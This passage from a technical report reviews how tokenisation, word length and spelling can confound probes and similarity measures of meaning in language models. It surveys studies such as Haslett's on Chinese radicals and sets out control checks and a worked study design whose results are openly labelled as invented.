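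Liao and Shi also used a probe to predict the number of syllables in a word. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1, the probe explained about 94 per cent of the variation for words whose tokens match their syllables, and 79 per cent for words whose token and syllable boundaries clearly differ. They conclude that badly placed token boundaries weaken a model's knowledge of sound.

The syllable result has a simpler explanation. If every token is a syllable, the number of tokens equals the number of syllables, so a probe can succeed by counting tokens. The results for BERT support this. BERT's input vectors include each token's position, and therefore how many tokens came before it. For words whose token and syllable boundaries matched, the probe explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in syllable count at the input layer, before BERT had processed the word.

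Length may also have affected the rhyme test. With slashes between the letters, the last token of a pair is a single letter. GPT-2's input vector for that token encodes only the letter and its position, yet the probe was right 71.7 per cent of the time using these vectors. The rhyming pairs were therefore probably longer or shorter, on average, than the others. Accuracy rose to 79.1 per cent in later layers, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result, but a probe for sound can get much of its score from the number of tokens or letters.

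### Removing length from analogies

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that word length can hide relations between meanings. They tested whether the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B form parallelograms like the one for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". To do this, they calculated the differences between all pairs of feature vectors and clustered similar ones. The differences between "Austria" and "Vienna" and between "Switzerland" and "Bern" should fall into one cluster if the four form a parallelogram, but the researchers found mostly noise.

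To find out why, they examined the model's early-layer hidden states for pairs of words with known relations. At layer 0, the differences between paired words' hidden states varied most along a direction that mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. A simplified example shows how this can keep two word pairs from forming a parallelogram. Suppose one coordinate represents the change in the number of letters and another represents the step from country to capital, which is 3 for both pairs. "Vienna" has one letter fewer than "Austria", and "Bern" has seven fewer than "Switzerland", so the differences are (−1, 3) and (−7, 3). Their cosine is 0.66, but it would be 1 without the first coordinate.

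Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, a method related to the one that Park and colleagues used to estimate category vectors. It looks for directions w that maximise

wᵀBw / wᵀWw.

Here B measures how much the average differences vary between relations, such as country–capital and male–female, and W measures how much the individual differences vary within a relation. The change in length varies a lot from one country–capital pair to the next, so it adds more to W than to B and the method discards it. Li and colleagues call the improvement in the clusters and parallelograms dramatic, but they show it only in plots and give no number. Another plot suggests that relations are easier to separate at layer 12 than in early layers.

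The result supports the idea that length can obscure an analogy, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing length. The method discards anything that varies within a relation, which could include aspects of meaning, such as the part of the world a country is in. It also uses the relation labels to choose the directions, and with enough dimensions it can separate groups whose members have nothing in common. Li and colleagues report no test on new pairs or with shuffled labels. They set out to study sparse-autoencoder features, but their evidence for the improvement comes from hidden states.

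### Chinese characters that share a token

Shared tokens are easier to separate from shared meaning in Chinese. Most characters contain a semantic radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for example, both contain the radical for "grass". Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and the standard encoding lists characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. Byte-level BPE tokenisers often merge these two bytes into one token. However, characters with different radicals can also share a first token where the list moves from one radical to the next.

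Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, used this mismatch to test GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each character appeared in four kinds of pair. These are the pairs for 骆 ("camel") in GPT-4o:

| Paired with | Same first token | Same radical |
|---|---|---|
| 骐 (spotted horse) | yes | yes |
| 骶 (tailbone) | yes | no |
| 驸 (extra horse) | no | yes |
| 隼 (falcon) | no | no |

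Haslett first asked the models whether the two characters contain the same radical. In a second experiment, the models rated how similar the characters are in meaning, from 1 to 5. In a third, they had to pick the odd one out of five characters, four of which shared both a radical and a first token. The table shows the separate effects of sharing a token and sharing a radical, adjusted for the characters' similarity in FastText, a model whose vectors for single characters ignore bytes and radicals.

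| Measure | Feature shared | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, same radical" (percentage points) | token | +22.4 | +54.2 | +43.4 |
| | radical | +56.8 | +36.5 | +18.7 |
| Similarity rating (points out of 5) | token | – | +0.26 | +0.74 |
| | radical | – | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Chosen as odd one out (percentage points) | token | −29.4 | −45.5 | −42.5 |
| | radical | −44.8 | −21.8 | −23.9 |

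The table omits the coefficients for GPT-4's ratings because the printed values do not match their test statistics, but both effects were positive. The columns are not directly comparable, because each tokeniser splits different characters. The characters that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 split tend to be rarer, which Haslett thinks is why shared tokens affected these two models more. Both models answered "Yes" more often for pairs like "camel" and "tailbone", which share only a token, than for pairs that share only a radical.

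Such errors have several possible explanations, not all of which involve meaning. The model's vectors for "camel" and "tailbone" may be too close. Or the vectors may be accurate, but the model may treat a shared token as a clue when it answers. The model may also lack information about how the characters are written and have to guess.

The answers to the radical questions are mainly evidence of guessing. Two random characters share a radical about 2 per cent of the time, but if they begin with the same token, the figure is 94 per cent in GPT-4o and 92 per cent in Llama 3.1. A model without access to the radicals will therefore usually be right if it answers "Yes" when the first tokens match. Haslett chose pairs for which this clue fails. The models do make mistakes on these pairs, but the mistakes are about how characters are written rather than what they mean.

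The similarity ratings are stronger evidence, because the question was about meaning and did not mention radicals. A shared token raised Llama 3.1's ratings as much as a shared radical did. FastText is a rough measure of meaning, so allowing for it may leave some real similarity in the results, but it is hard to see how "camel" and "tailbone" are similar. The ratings still don't show whether the vectors are too close or whether the models used shared tokens as a clue. Haslett also leaves open whether tokens influence the model while it answers or shaped it during training. The characters also appeared without context, and context would normally reduce the influence of a misleading token.

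The odd-one-out task is harder to interpret because the prompt did not tell the models what kind of difference to look for. Grouping characters by how they are written is a reasonable answer. The radical is also an unreliable guide to meaning. The character for "arrogant", for example, contains the radical for "horse".

### Suffixes in European languages

Haslett repeated the odd-one-out task in twelve European languages to see whether word endings have the same effect. In four of the five words, the tokeniser kept a shared grammatical suffix as a separate last token. In one English example, the four words were "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping", which all end in the token "ing" in GPT-4. The fifth word, "whimpering", has the same suffix, but its last token is "pering". All five words had the same number of tokens, length in bytes and part of speech, and a similar frequency.

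| Fifth word | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same suffix, same last token | about 20% | about 20% |
| Same suffix, different last token | 34% | 26% |
| Different suffix | over 90% | about 60% |

The figures show how often the models chose the fifth word, where chance is 20 per cent. The models chose it more often when it had a different last token. This effect was significant in all three models for English, but not in every language. For example, GPT-4 showed no clear effect in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 showed none in five of the twelve languages.

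When all five words have the same suffix, there is no right answer, so the models may have used the tokens to break the tie. The result shows that the models can still detect token boundaries in familiar English words even though they combine each word's pieces, but not that the meaning of "whimpering" is distorted. The much larger effect of a different suffix suggests that the models usually recognise suffixes even though their tokenisers often cut words in the wrong place.

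### Looking for the effect in hidden states

Researchers have to measure vectors as well as answers to find out whether shared tokens distort representations. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, did both for pairs of words in 17 languages. They asked GPT-4o for ratings and odd-one-out choices, and took hidden states from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with their reference, which was again FastText.

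| Measure | No shared token | Shared token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ratings | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o odd-one-out choices | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 hidden states | 0.26 | 0.14 |

All three measures agreed less with FastText when the words shared a token. Word pairs with low FastText similarity tended to get high similarity scores from the models if they shared a token. FastText builds its word vectors partly from strings of letters, so it probably already gives such pairs somewhat higher scores, which makes the effect more convincing.

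The hidden-state result has a weakness, however. Haslett and colleagues compared two words by averaging the cosines between every token of one and every token of the other. The tokeniser splits the French words "morphine" and "aspirine" into "morph" and "ine", and "aspir" and "ine", so one of the four cosines compares the two "ine" tokens. If that cosine is 0.8 and the other three are 0.2, the shared piece raises the average from 0.2 to 0.35. The method therefore cannot distinguish a distorted representation of the whole word from a hidden state that still partly represents the shared piece itself. Even so, the two hidden states at "ine" should mostly represent "morphine" and "aspirine" by layer 12, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole effect.

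People are also sensitive to shared pieces. The word pairs came from an experiment in which participants saw one word and then quickly decided whether a second string of letters was a real word. They recognised the second word faster if it ended in the same token as the first, even after the researchers allowed for the number of letters in the shared ending. A model that associates "morphine" with "aspirine" because of their form may therefore resemble a human reader. But researchers studying meaning cannot tell from a similarity score whether form or meaning produced it.

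### Why longer tokens are not a simple cure

If misleading pieces cause these errors, a larger vocabulary that splits fewer words seems likely to reduce them. GPT-4 splits 89 per cent of the 4,895 characters in Haslett's database, while GPT-4o, with twice the vocabulary, splits 57 per cent. Haslett tested this by comparing characters that are single tokens with characters that the tokeniser splits into three single bytes. The table shows how likely the models were to give the answer that matches the radicals.

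| Task | Model | Three tokens | One token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a shared radical | GPT-4 | 98.6% | 21.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 99.9% | 43.2% |
| Pick the character with a different radical | GPT-4 | 98.7% | 40.9% |
| | GPT-4o | 99.8% | 58.9% |

The models did far worse on single-token characters, even though these are more common and should be more familiar. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance in GPT-4, but it is less certain in GPT-4o, where the three-token condition had only 17 pairs with a shared radical and nine groups with an odd one out.

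There is strong evidence here that the models scored poorly on single-token characters because they lacked access to spelling. When characters were split into three tokens, shared first bytes were usually enough to identify a shared radical, because the characters with different radicals were sampled at random. When each character was one token, the models had to have learned which radical it contains. Their low scores do not show that they misunderstood the characters. "Time" (时) and "star" (星) share the radical for "sun", but a model that judged them by meaning would have little reason to group them together.

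Longer tokens solve one problem for researchers, since two different single-token words cannot share a piece. But they can also hide useful relations between words. "Government", "governance" and "governor" are each one token in all three models, so the input doesn't show that they share "govern", and the models have to learn the connection from how the words are used. Letters also seem harder to recover from longer tokens. In one of Sato and Sasano's small models, the letter probe was right 80.4 per cent of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3 per cent for those of seven or more.

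A larger vocabulary also leaves the rarest words split, and these are the words whose pieces are likely to influence a model most. It can therefore reduce the number of words affected but make the effect larger for those still split, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o's Chinese characters. Haslett suggests models that read single bytes as a possible solution. Such models would have better access to spelling, but many more words would share pieces, and these experiments do not show how that would affect similarity.

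### When form and meaning go together

Words that share a token often have related meanings, although this report has so far treated shared tokens as a source of error. *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* (Haslett and Cai, 2025) measured this in 41 languages with the tokenisers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It compared 100,000 pairs of words that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe" (" bat"), with two control groups of the same size. Pairs in the first control group share a string as long as a typical token, such as "ton" in "baton" and "glutton". Pairs in the second are random, such as "baton" and "dog".

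Similarity was measured with FastText and word2vec vectors for whole words, so the result does not depend on the hidden states of a language model. In languages other than English, pairs with a shared token were on average 52 per cent more similar than random pairs by the FastText measure, and 57 per cent by word2vec. They were 12 and 8 per cent more similar, respectively, than pairs that shared a string of matched length. Most of the increase over random pairs therefore comes from sharing a string of letters, and the tokeniser's choice of string adds a smaller amount.

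A token can be informative without being a morpheme. For example, many words that start with the fragment "enc", such as "encodings" and "encodified", are related. Pairs with a shared token were more similar than the controls even when an automatic word-splitting program found no morpheme in common. Some of these pairs may share a historical root, as "purse" and "bursary" do, and the program may also have missed some morphemes.

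Haslett and Cai's results show that tokens contain information about meaning, but they don't show that models use it. They found that, among less common languages, GPT-4 did better on a knowledge test in those with informative tokens. But the languages with informative tokens often resemble English or use the Latin alphabet, which could also explain the better scores.

The overlap between form and meaning makes it risky to remove all traces of form from a model's vectors. Suppose f is a direction of length 1 that represents a feature of spelling, and m is a direction of length 1 that represents a feature of meaning. Projecting m away from f gives

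m − (m·f) f,

whose squared length is 1 − (m·f)². If f = (1, 0) and m = (0.6, 0.8), the projection leaves (0, 0.8), so 36 per cent of the squared length of the meaning direction disappears along with the spelling. For example, a direction that detects the letter "y" probably also separates adverbs from other words, and removing it would make adverbs harder to recognise. Partial correlation, which adjusts similarity scores for overlap in form, has the same difficulty.

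The direction of the error depends on the words. "Teacher" and "teaching" share both letters and meaning, and no calculation on that pair alone can show how much of their similarity comes from each. Pairs that are similar in form or meaning, but not both, are more informative. "Teacher" and "tutor" are related in meaning but have little spelling in common, while "camel" and "tailbone" share a token in GPT-4o's tokeniser but almost no meaning.

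## Checks that separate meaning from tokenisation

A pattern in a model's vectors can come from meaning, word frequency, spelling, the choice of tokens or the metric, and often comes from several of these at once. No single check covers them all. Each check either holds one possible cause constant or changes only that cause. The first checks need only a different word list or a different way of dividing the list, while later ones require running the model again or using several models.

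### Keep all forms of a word together

To stop variants such as " dog" and " dogs" from inflating a test score, researchers can split the data by lemma. They look up each token's dictionary form and put all forms of a word in either the training set or the test set, so that no word appears in both.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much probe accuracy depends on having variants of the same word in both the training and test sets. They trained probes on unembedding vectors to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. With an ordinary split, 37 per cent of the category members in the test set had a variant in the training set. Keeping variants together lowered overall accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, where chance is 0.5, although one category fell to chance. They grouped only variants that differ in capital letters or spaces, so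 plurals may still have raised the lower figure slightly.

The risk is greater with hidden states, because the same word can appear in many sentences. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) cites a study in which probes accurately predicted even a random feature when the training and test data shared words.

In studies of word pairs, both words in a test pair should be absent from the probe's training set. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier probe of BERT that judged whether one word names a more general category than another. Its accuracy was above 0.90 when one of the two words had appeared in training and below 0.60 when neither had. If one word is familiar, a probe can succeed by learning something about that word instead of the relation. However, as *HyperLex* (2016) notes,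 the stricter split discards every pair that has one word in the training set and the other in the test set. If 70 per cent of the words go into the training set and the pairs are random, 42 per cent of the pairs are lost.

Splitting by lemma does not keep "bulldog" and "sheepdog" together, or multi-token words that end in the same token. A researcher can group these words too, but that leaves fewer independent groups.

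### Match words on frequency, length and token count

Animal names may differ from other words in frequency, length and how often the tokeniser splits them. To test whether these differences produce a result, the researcher matches each animal name with a random word of similar frequency and length and the same number of tokens. The researcher repeats this to make, say, 1,000 matched lists, then runs each list through the whole analysis as if it were a category, from estimating the concept vector to calculating the final score. If the animals score no higher than the random lists, the method can produce the pattern from words with no shared meaning.

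He et al. used matched random sets and also trained probes on metadata alone (a token's frequency, length, vector length, spacing and type). A metadata probe shows how much of the score of a probe trained on the full vectors could be explained by metadata. If chance were 50 per cent, the metadata probe were 75 per cent accurate and the full-vector probe were 80 per cent accurate, metadata could account for 25 of the 30 points above chance.

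Matching word lists controls only for the properties on which they are matched. Animal names are concrete nouns, so a random list with many abstract nouns or verbs would still differ from them in concreteness or part of speech. Names of tools or furniture make a stricter comparison because they are also concrete nouns. Close matching also excludes words that have no counterpart, such as very common short names, so the result applies only to the words that remain.

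### Shuffle the right units

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would give a result as strong as the real one. The researcher shuffles the category labels B times, repeats the analysis each time and counts the b shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

With 4 such shuffles out of 999, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The added 1 represents the real arrangement, so p can never be zero. A study of many categories therefore needs many shuffles. For the 957 WordNet categories in Gemma, if every p-value is multiplied by 957 to correct for multiple tests, no category can reach 0.05 with fewer than 19,139 shuffles.

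What is shuffled matters more than how many times it is shuffled. Free shuffling, as in the WordNet study, removes the effects of meaning, frequency and variants together, so it cannot show which of them produced the score. Restricting the shuffle in two ways makes the test more informative.

First, shuffling should keep all forms of a word together. Suppose a category has 20 words, each with four forms whose vectors are almost identical. Shuffling tokens individually treats the 80 vectors as independent observations, which makes the standard error half as large as it should be. A result that seems to be four standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.00006) is then only two standard errors away (p ≈ 0.05).

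Second, labels should be shuffled only within bins of words with similar frequency, length and token count, as He and colleagues did. Every shuffled data set then keeps the relation between the labels and those properties, so the properties cannot explain why the real labels score higher. The bins have to be narrow enough to match words closely but wide enough to contain several categories, since shuffling the labels in a bin that contains only animals changes nothing. A property that the bins do not cover can still produce a very small p-value.

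### Use control tasks for probes

A probe may also succeed by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They illustrated it with parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model:

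| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at learning arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Control tasks are uninformative for probes of vocabulary vectors when the data are split by lemma. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can learn a word's random label only if the word is in the training data. A split by lemma keeps every test word out of the training data, so control accuracy will be at chance and selectivity adds nothing to the ordinary score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, similarly argues that control tasks do not apply when a probe cannot memorise labels by word.

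Random labels assigned according to a suspected artefact can show whether a probe could exploit it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used them for a different artefact, a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gave all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. To test for tokenisation effects, a researcher could give all words with the same last piece the same random label. If a probe can then label new words correctly, the vectors contain information about the last piece, and a probe for meaning could be using it too.

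A probe that recognised names of fish by the piece "fish" could be highly selective without detecting their meaning. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to show that a representation encodes the property in question, but this conclusion is too strong when tokenisation could explain the result.

Low selectivity is also hard to interpret, because it may be due to the vectors rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one type of probe was 74.48 per cent accurate on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, and argues that the vectors may contain information that helps with random labels. Selectivity also varied with the vectors in Hewitt and Liang's results. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4),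 perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a measure that does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between reading a property from vectors and learning the task. They recommend using the best available probe and measuring what the vectors add to a simpler source of information:

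gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The gain is H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R), where T is the label, R is the vector, c(R) is the part of its information that the control keeps, and H is the remaining uncertainty. If letter counts and token count leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty about whether a word names an animal, and the full vector leaves 0.3, the gain is 0.5 bits. The control should contain only limited information about form, because a word's full spelling identifies the word and therefore its category, so the gain over full spelling would be zero by definition. Pimentel and colleagues used vectors for whole words as their control and found that BERT added information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

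### Adjust for form with partial correlation

Many studies correlate similarity in the vectors with similarity in meaning, and similar spelling can inflate that correlation. Partial correlation estimates what remains after adjusting for form. Suppose that, across many pairs of words, geometry correlates 0.5 with meaning and 0.6 with surface form, and that meaning correlates 0.5 with form. The partial correlation of geometry with meaning is

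(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.2 / √0.48 ≈ 0.29.

The numerator removes the part of the correlation that form could produce, and the denominator rescales the result to allow for the variation that form explains. Geometry still correlates with meaning after this adjustment, but much more weakly than before. The partial correlation of geometry with form, adjusting for meaning, is 0.47, so form is the better predictor here.

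The partial correlation depends on how well the researcher measures form. If a better measure of form correlated 0.75 with geometry and 0.625 with meaning, the partial correlation between geometry and meaning would fall to 0.06. A crude measure, such as the number of shared letters, can therefore leave a large artefact. The method can also remove some real similarity in meaning, and it adjusts only for linear relations.

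Standard significance tests do not work here because the pairs share words. A set of 80 words makes 3,160 pairs, and each word appears in 79 of them. So the researcher should shuffle words rather than pairs, again within bins of words with similar form.

### Change the tokens but not the word

Artificial splits can also serve as a control, because they change a word's tokens but not its meaning. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between a word's hidden states under 50 random tokenisations, for 1,000 common English words. These distances need to be compared with the distances between different words. If the hidden states for two tokenisations of "dog" are further apart than those for "dog" and "cat", they cannot support fine comparisons of meaning.

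Testing a word with one alternative split is not enough, because Busigin and Pinter found that a model may rebuild a word from one split but not from another. Steger and colleagues found that an existing method for making random splits favours some of them, so it is better to choose among all possible splits with equal probability. The results apply only to the model tested, since models differ greatly in how well they process unusual splits.

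A crossed design can show whether a probe relies on tokenisation. The researcher trains a probe to distinguish mammals from birds, using only mammal names that are single tokens and bird names that are split into several, and then tests it on new names with this pattern reversed. A probe that learned the kind of animal will still do well, but one that learned to detect split words will be wrong almost every time. Accuracy well below 50 per cent therefore shows that the probe relied on tokenisation.

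Forcing a word to split into several tokens works as a check only for hidden states, and only for words that are normally a single token. If a pattern disappears after the split, the model may have failed to rebuild the word from its pieces, so tokenisation did not necessarily cause the original pattern.

For vocabulary vectors, the equivalent check is to repeat the analysis with " dog", "dog" and " Dog". The comparison should include only words that have all three forms in the vocabulary, so that the word list stays the same. A result that holds for only one form may be an artefact of that form, although rarer forms can also do worse because they received less training. If the forms agree, the result could still come from their shared spelling.

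### Recompute the metric on a filtered vocabulary

Centring and whitening use the mean and covariance of the whole vocabulary, so code fragments and foreign scripts may affect the measured similarity of English words. To test this, the researcher recalculates the mean and covariance from whole English words only, with one form per lemma, and measures every similarity again. Using fewer words also makes the covariance less accurate, so the researcher repeats the test with random subsets of the full vocabulary, each the same size as the filtered one, to see how much of the change comes from size alone. If the similarities change with the filtered vocabulary but not with the random subsets, they depended on the excluded tokens.

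The check needs many more words than the vectors have dimensions, and with fewer words than dimensions the covariance matrix has no inverse. Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 nouns, about six per dimension in Gemma 2B. Busigin and Pinter's 8,933 single-token words provide only two per dimension in Llama 2. Filtering also leaves mostly common words, which biases the vocabulary, and it cannot undo the influence that the excluded tokens had on the other vectors during training.

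### Compare with whole-word vectors

Subword tokens are not needed to produce a pattern if it also appears when the same words are analysed in the same way using word2vec, as Nava and Wyart found for WordNet's hierarchy. The two sets of vectors should have the same number of dimensions, and Nava and Wyart used 2,048 for both word2vec and Gemma. FastText is less suitable as a baseline because it uses strings of letters.

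Finding the pattern in both models does not prove that it has the same cause in each, and word frequency can affect word2vec too. If the pattern appears only in the language model, it could be an artefact or something word2vec failed to learn. The word2vec baseline also helps check the word list. If even word2vec shows no difference between mammals and fish, the list may be too small or badly chosen to reveal one.

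### Compare models that differ only in their tokeniser

Ordinary models differ in training data and design as well as tokenisation, so several groups have trained families of models that differ mainly in their tokeniser. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released 14 such models in *TokSuite*. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) trained a family called VISTA and compared it with TokSuite and an earlier family by Schmidt and colleagues. *TokEval* (2026) adds models with 46 tokenisers.

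| Family | Parameters | Differences between tokenisers | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite | about 1 billion, excluding token vectors | 14 existing tokenisers, one of them byte-level | five languages together |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 350 million | 54 combinations of methods for building the vocabulary and splitting text | English |
| VISTA | 130 or 350 million | BPE or Unigram, with 8,192 to 114,688 tokens | one of five languages per model |
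| *TokEval* | 1.27 billion | 44 purpose-built and two existing tokenisers | mainly natural language, or mainly maths and code |

Two models' vectors have different coordinates, so researchers compare similarities between words instead. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) calculated cosines between 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated them across models. Most correlations within a family were high, but those models shared a tokeniser and could have shared its artefacts. Different tokenisers may not be independent either, since *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that the vocabularies of recent open models often overlap by more than 60 per cent. Spelling can also produce agreement. When Shravan calculated token vectors purely from bytes, the lists of nearest neighbours under six tokenisers had a mean overlap of 0.48, where 1 means identical lists.

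Word pairs that share a token under only one of two tokenisers provide a sharper test. The table shows invented similarities for two models:

| Word pairs | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| share a token only in model A | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| share no token in either model | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The second row shows that model A gives slightly higher similarities in general. Subtracting this difference leaves 0.10 as the estimated effect of the shared token. Because the words are the same for both models, differences in meaning, spelling and frequency between the two groups of pairs largely cancel out.

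Even these families do not isolate the tokeniser perfectly. All TokSuite models trained on the same number of tokens, but that was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser. The models also range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because larger vocabularies need more vectors. Tokens shared by several vocabularies started from the same random vectors, so rare tokens whose vectors barely changed during training could look similar across models for that reason alone.

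Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its vectors. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested 54 tokenisers and found that, in every language, the tokeniser had a larger effect than the seed on how well a model predicted text. Because that result concerns text prediction, a study of similarity needs its own comparison between seeds. It also needs more than two tokenisers to identify which tokeniser property causes a difference. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues found no tokeniser measure that reliably predicted performance across families, languages and tasks.

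### Test a model that reads bytes

A byte-level model has no subword vocabulary, so if it groups words the same way other models do, subword tokens cannot be the only cause of the grouping. TokSuite includes one byte-level model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level and subword models of up to 3 billion parameters side by side in *Byte Language Models*.

Byte-level models still have to build words from pieces. When Wang and colleagues asked one to copy a string of words without spaces, attention in the middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. They then made 7 of the model's 28 layers process averages over short stretches of text instead of single bytes. Performance hardly changed when these were late layers, but the same change greatly reduced the subword model's performance. The byte-level model therefore seems to form its own units, and researchers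 still have to choose a position and layer at which the word is complete.

Using bytes instead of subwords may increase the influence of spelling. On CUTE, a test of spelling and word manipulation, the byte-level model with 1 billion parameters scored 99.6 per cent and the subword model 76.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave their byte-level models learned vectors for short sequences of bytes, so words that share letters can still share part of their input. Testing a byte-level model can therefore rule out a particular subword vocabulary as the cause of a pattern, but it cannot rule out spelling.

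### A study of animal kinds

A study of whether a model groups mammals, birds, fish and insects by kind can combine these checks. The researcher takes animal names from WordNet and drops those with a common unrelated meaning, such as "crane" and "bass", and those whose spelling indicates the kind, such as "catfish", "blackbird" and "dragonfly". The researcher separately examines a few names whose spelling suggests the wrong kind, such as "silverfish" (an insect) and "seahorse" (a fish).

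The final list has 20 names per kind, in the singular. Ten are single tokens and ten are split into several. Each ten contains five more common and five rarer names, with the same frequency limits for every kind. This creates four groups of 20 names, with five of each kind in every group. Average length should also be similar. If one kind has too few suitable names, the researcher shortens the lists for all four kinds before looking at any vectors.

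The researcher places each name, preceded by a space, after ten neutral openings such as "The next word is". The hidden state at the name's last token, taken halfway through the layers, is averaged over the ten openings. The researcher then computes separate averages for single-token names and split names, and subtracts from each name the average for its group. Because each kind is equally common in both groups, this removes the general difference between single-token and split names but keeps the differences between kinds.

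The main score, G, is the average cosine of the 760 pairs of the same kind minus the average cosine of the 2,400 pairs of different kinds. To test it, the researcher shuffles the kind labels 9,999 times within each group of 20. For comparison, the researcher also calculates the score for all available names in all their forms, without matching and without restricting the shuffling to groups.

The crossed test uses the 40 single-token names, which can be given to the model whole or split. It omits the subtraction, which would hide the effect of splitting. For each pair of kinds, half the names are used to compute an average vector for each kind, with one kind's names whole and the other's split. The remaining names are given with the tokenisation reversed, and each is assigned to the kind with the nearer average.

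The researcher writes down the last column of this table before running the model. The results are invented.

| Analysis | Result | What would count as an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| All names and forms, unmatched | G = 0.14, p = 0.0001 | nothing; this is the uncorrected result |
| Word2vec, 80 matched names | G = 0.11, p = 0.0001 | nothing, but p above 0.05 makes the study inconclusive |
| **Language model, 80 matched names** | **G = 0.08, p = 0.0004** | **p above 0.05, if both rows above are significant** |
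| Same, without pairs that share a piece | G = 0.07, p = 0.0009 | p above 0.05, if the main result is significant |
| Partial correlation of cosine with same kind, adjusting for spelling | 0.21, p = 0.0006 | p above 0.05, if the ordinary correlation is significant |
| Crossed test with forced splits | 78% correct | clearly below 50% |
| TokSuite models, groups rebuilt for each tokeniser | G above 0 in 13 of 14 | G above 0 only where names of the same kind share pieces |

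These results would support grouping by kind. The two lists contain different names, so the drop from 0.14 to 0.08 does not measure the size of the artefact. If the main test had given p = 0.30, with the first two rows unchanged, the researcher would report the original grouping as an artefact of variants, frequency or splitting. The test could still have missed a weak grouping, so the report should include the range of G in the shuffled data.

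The result could still reflect habitat rather than type of animal, since fish live in water and most mammals do not. The mammal list should therefore include "whale", "dolphin" and "walrus", and the researcher should report separately whether these words are closer to the other mammal words or to the fish words.
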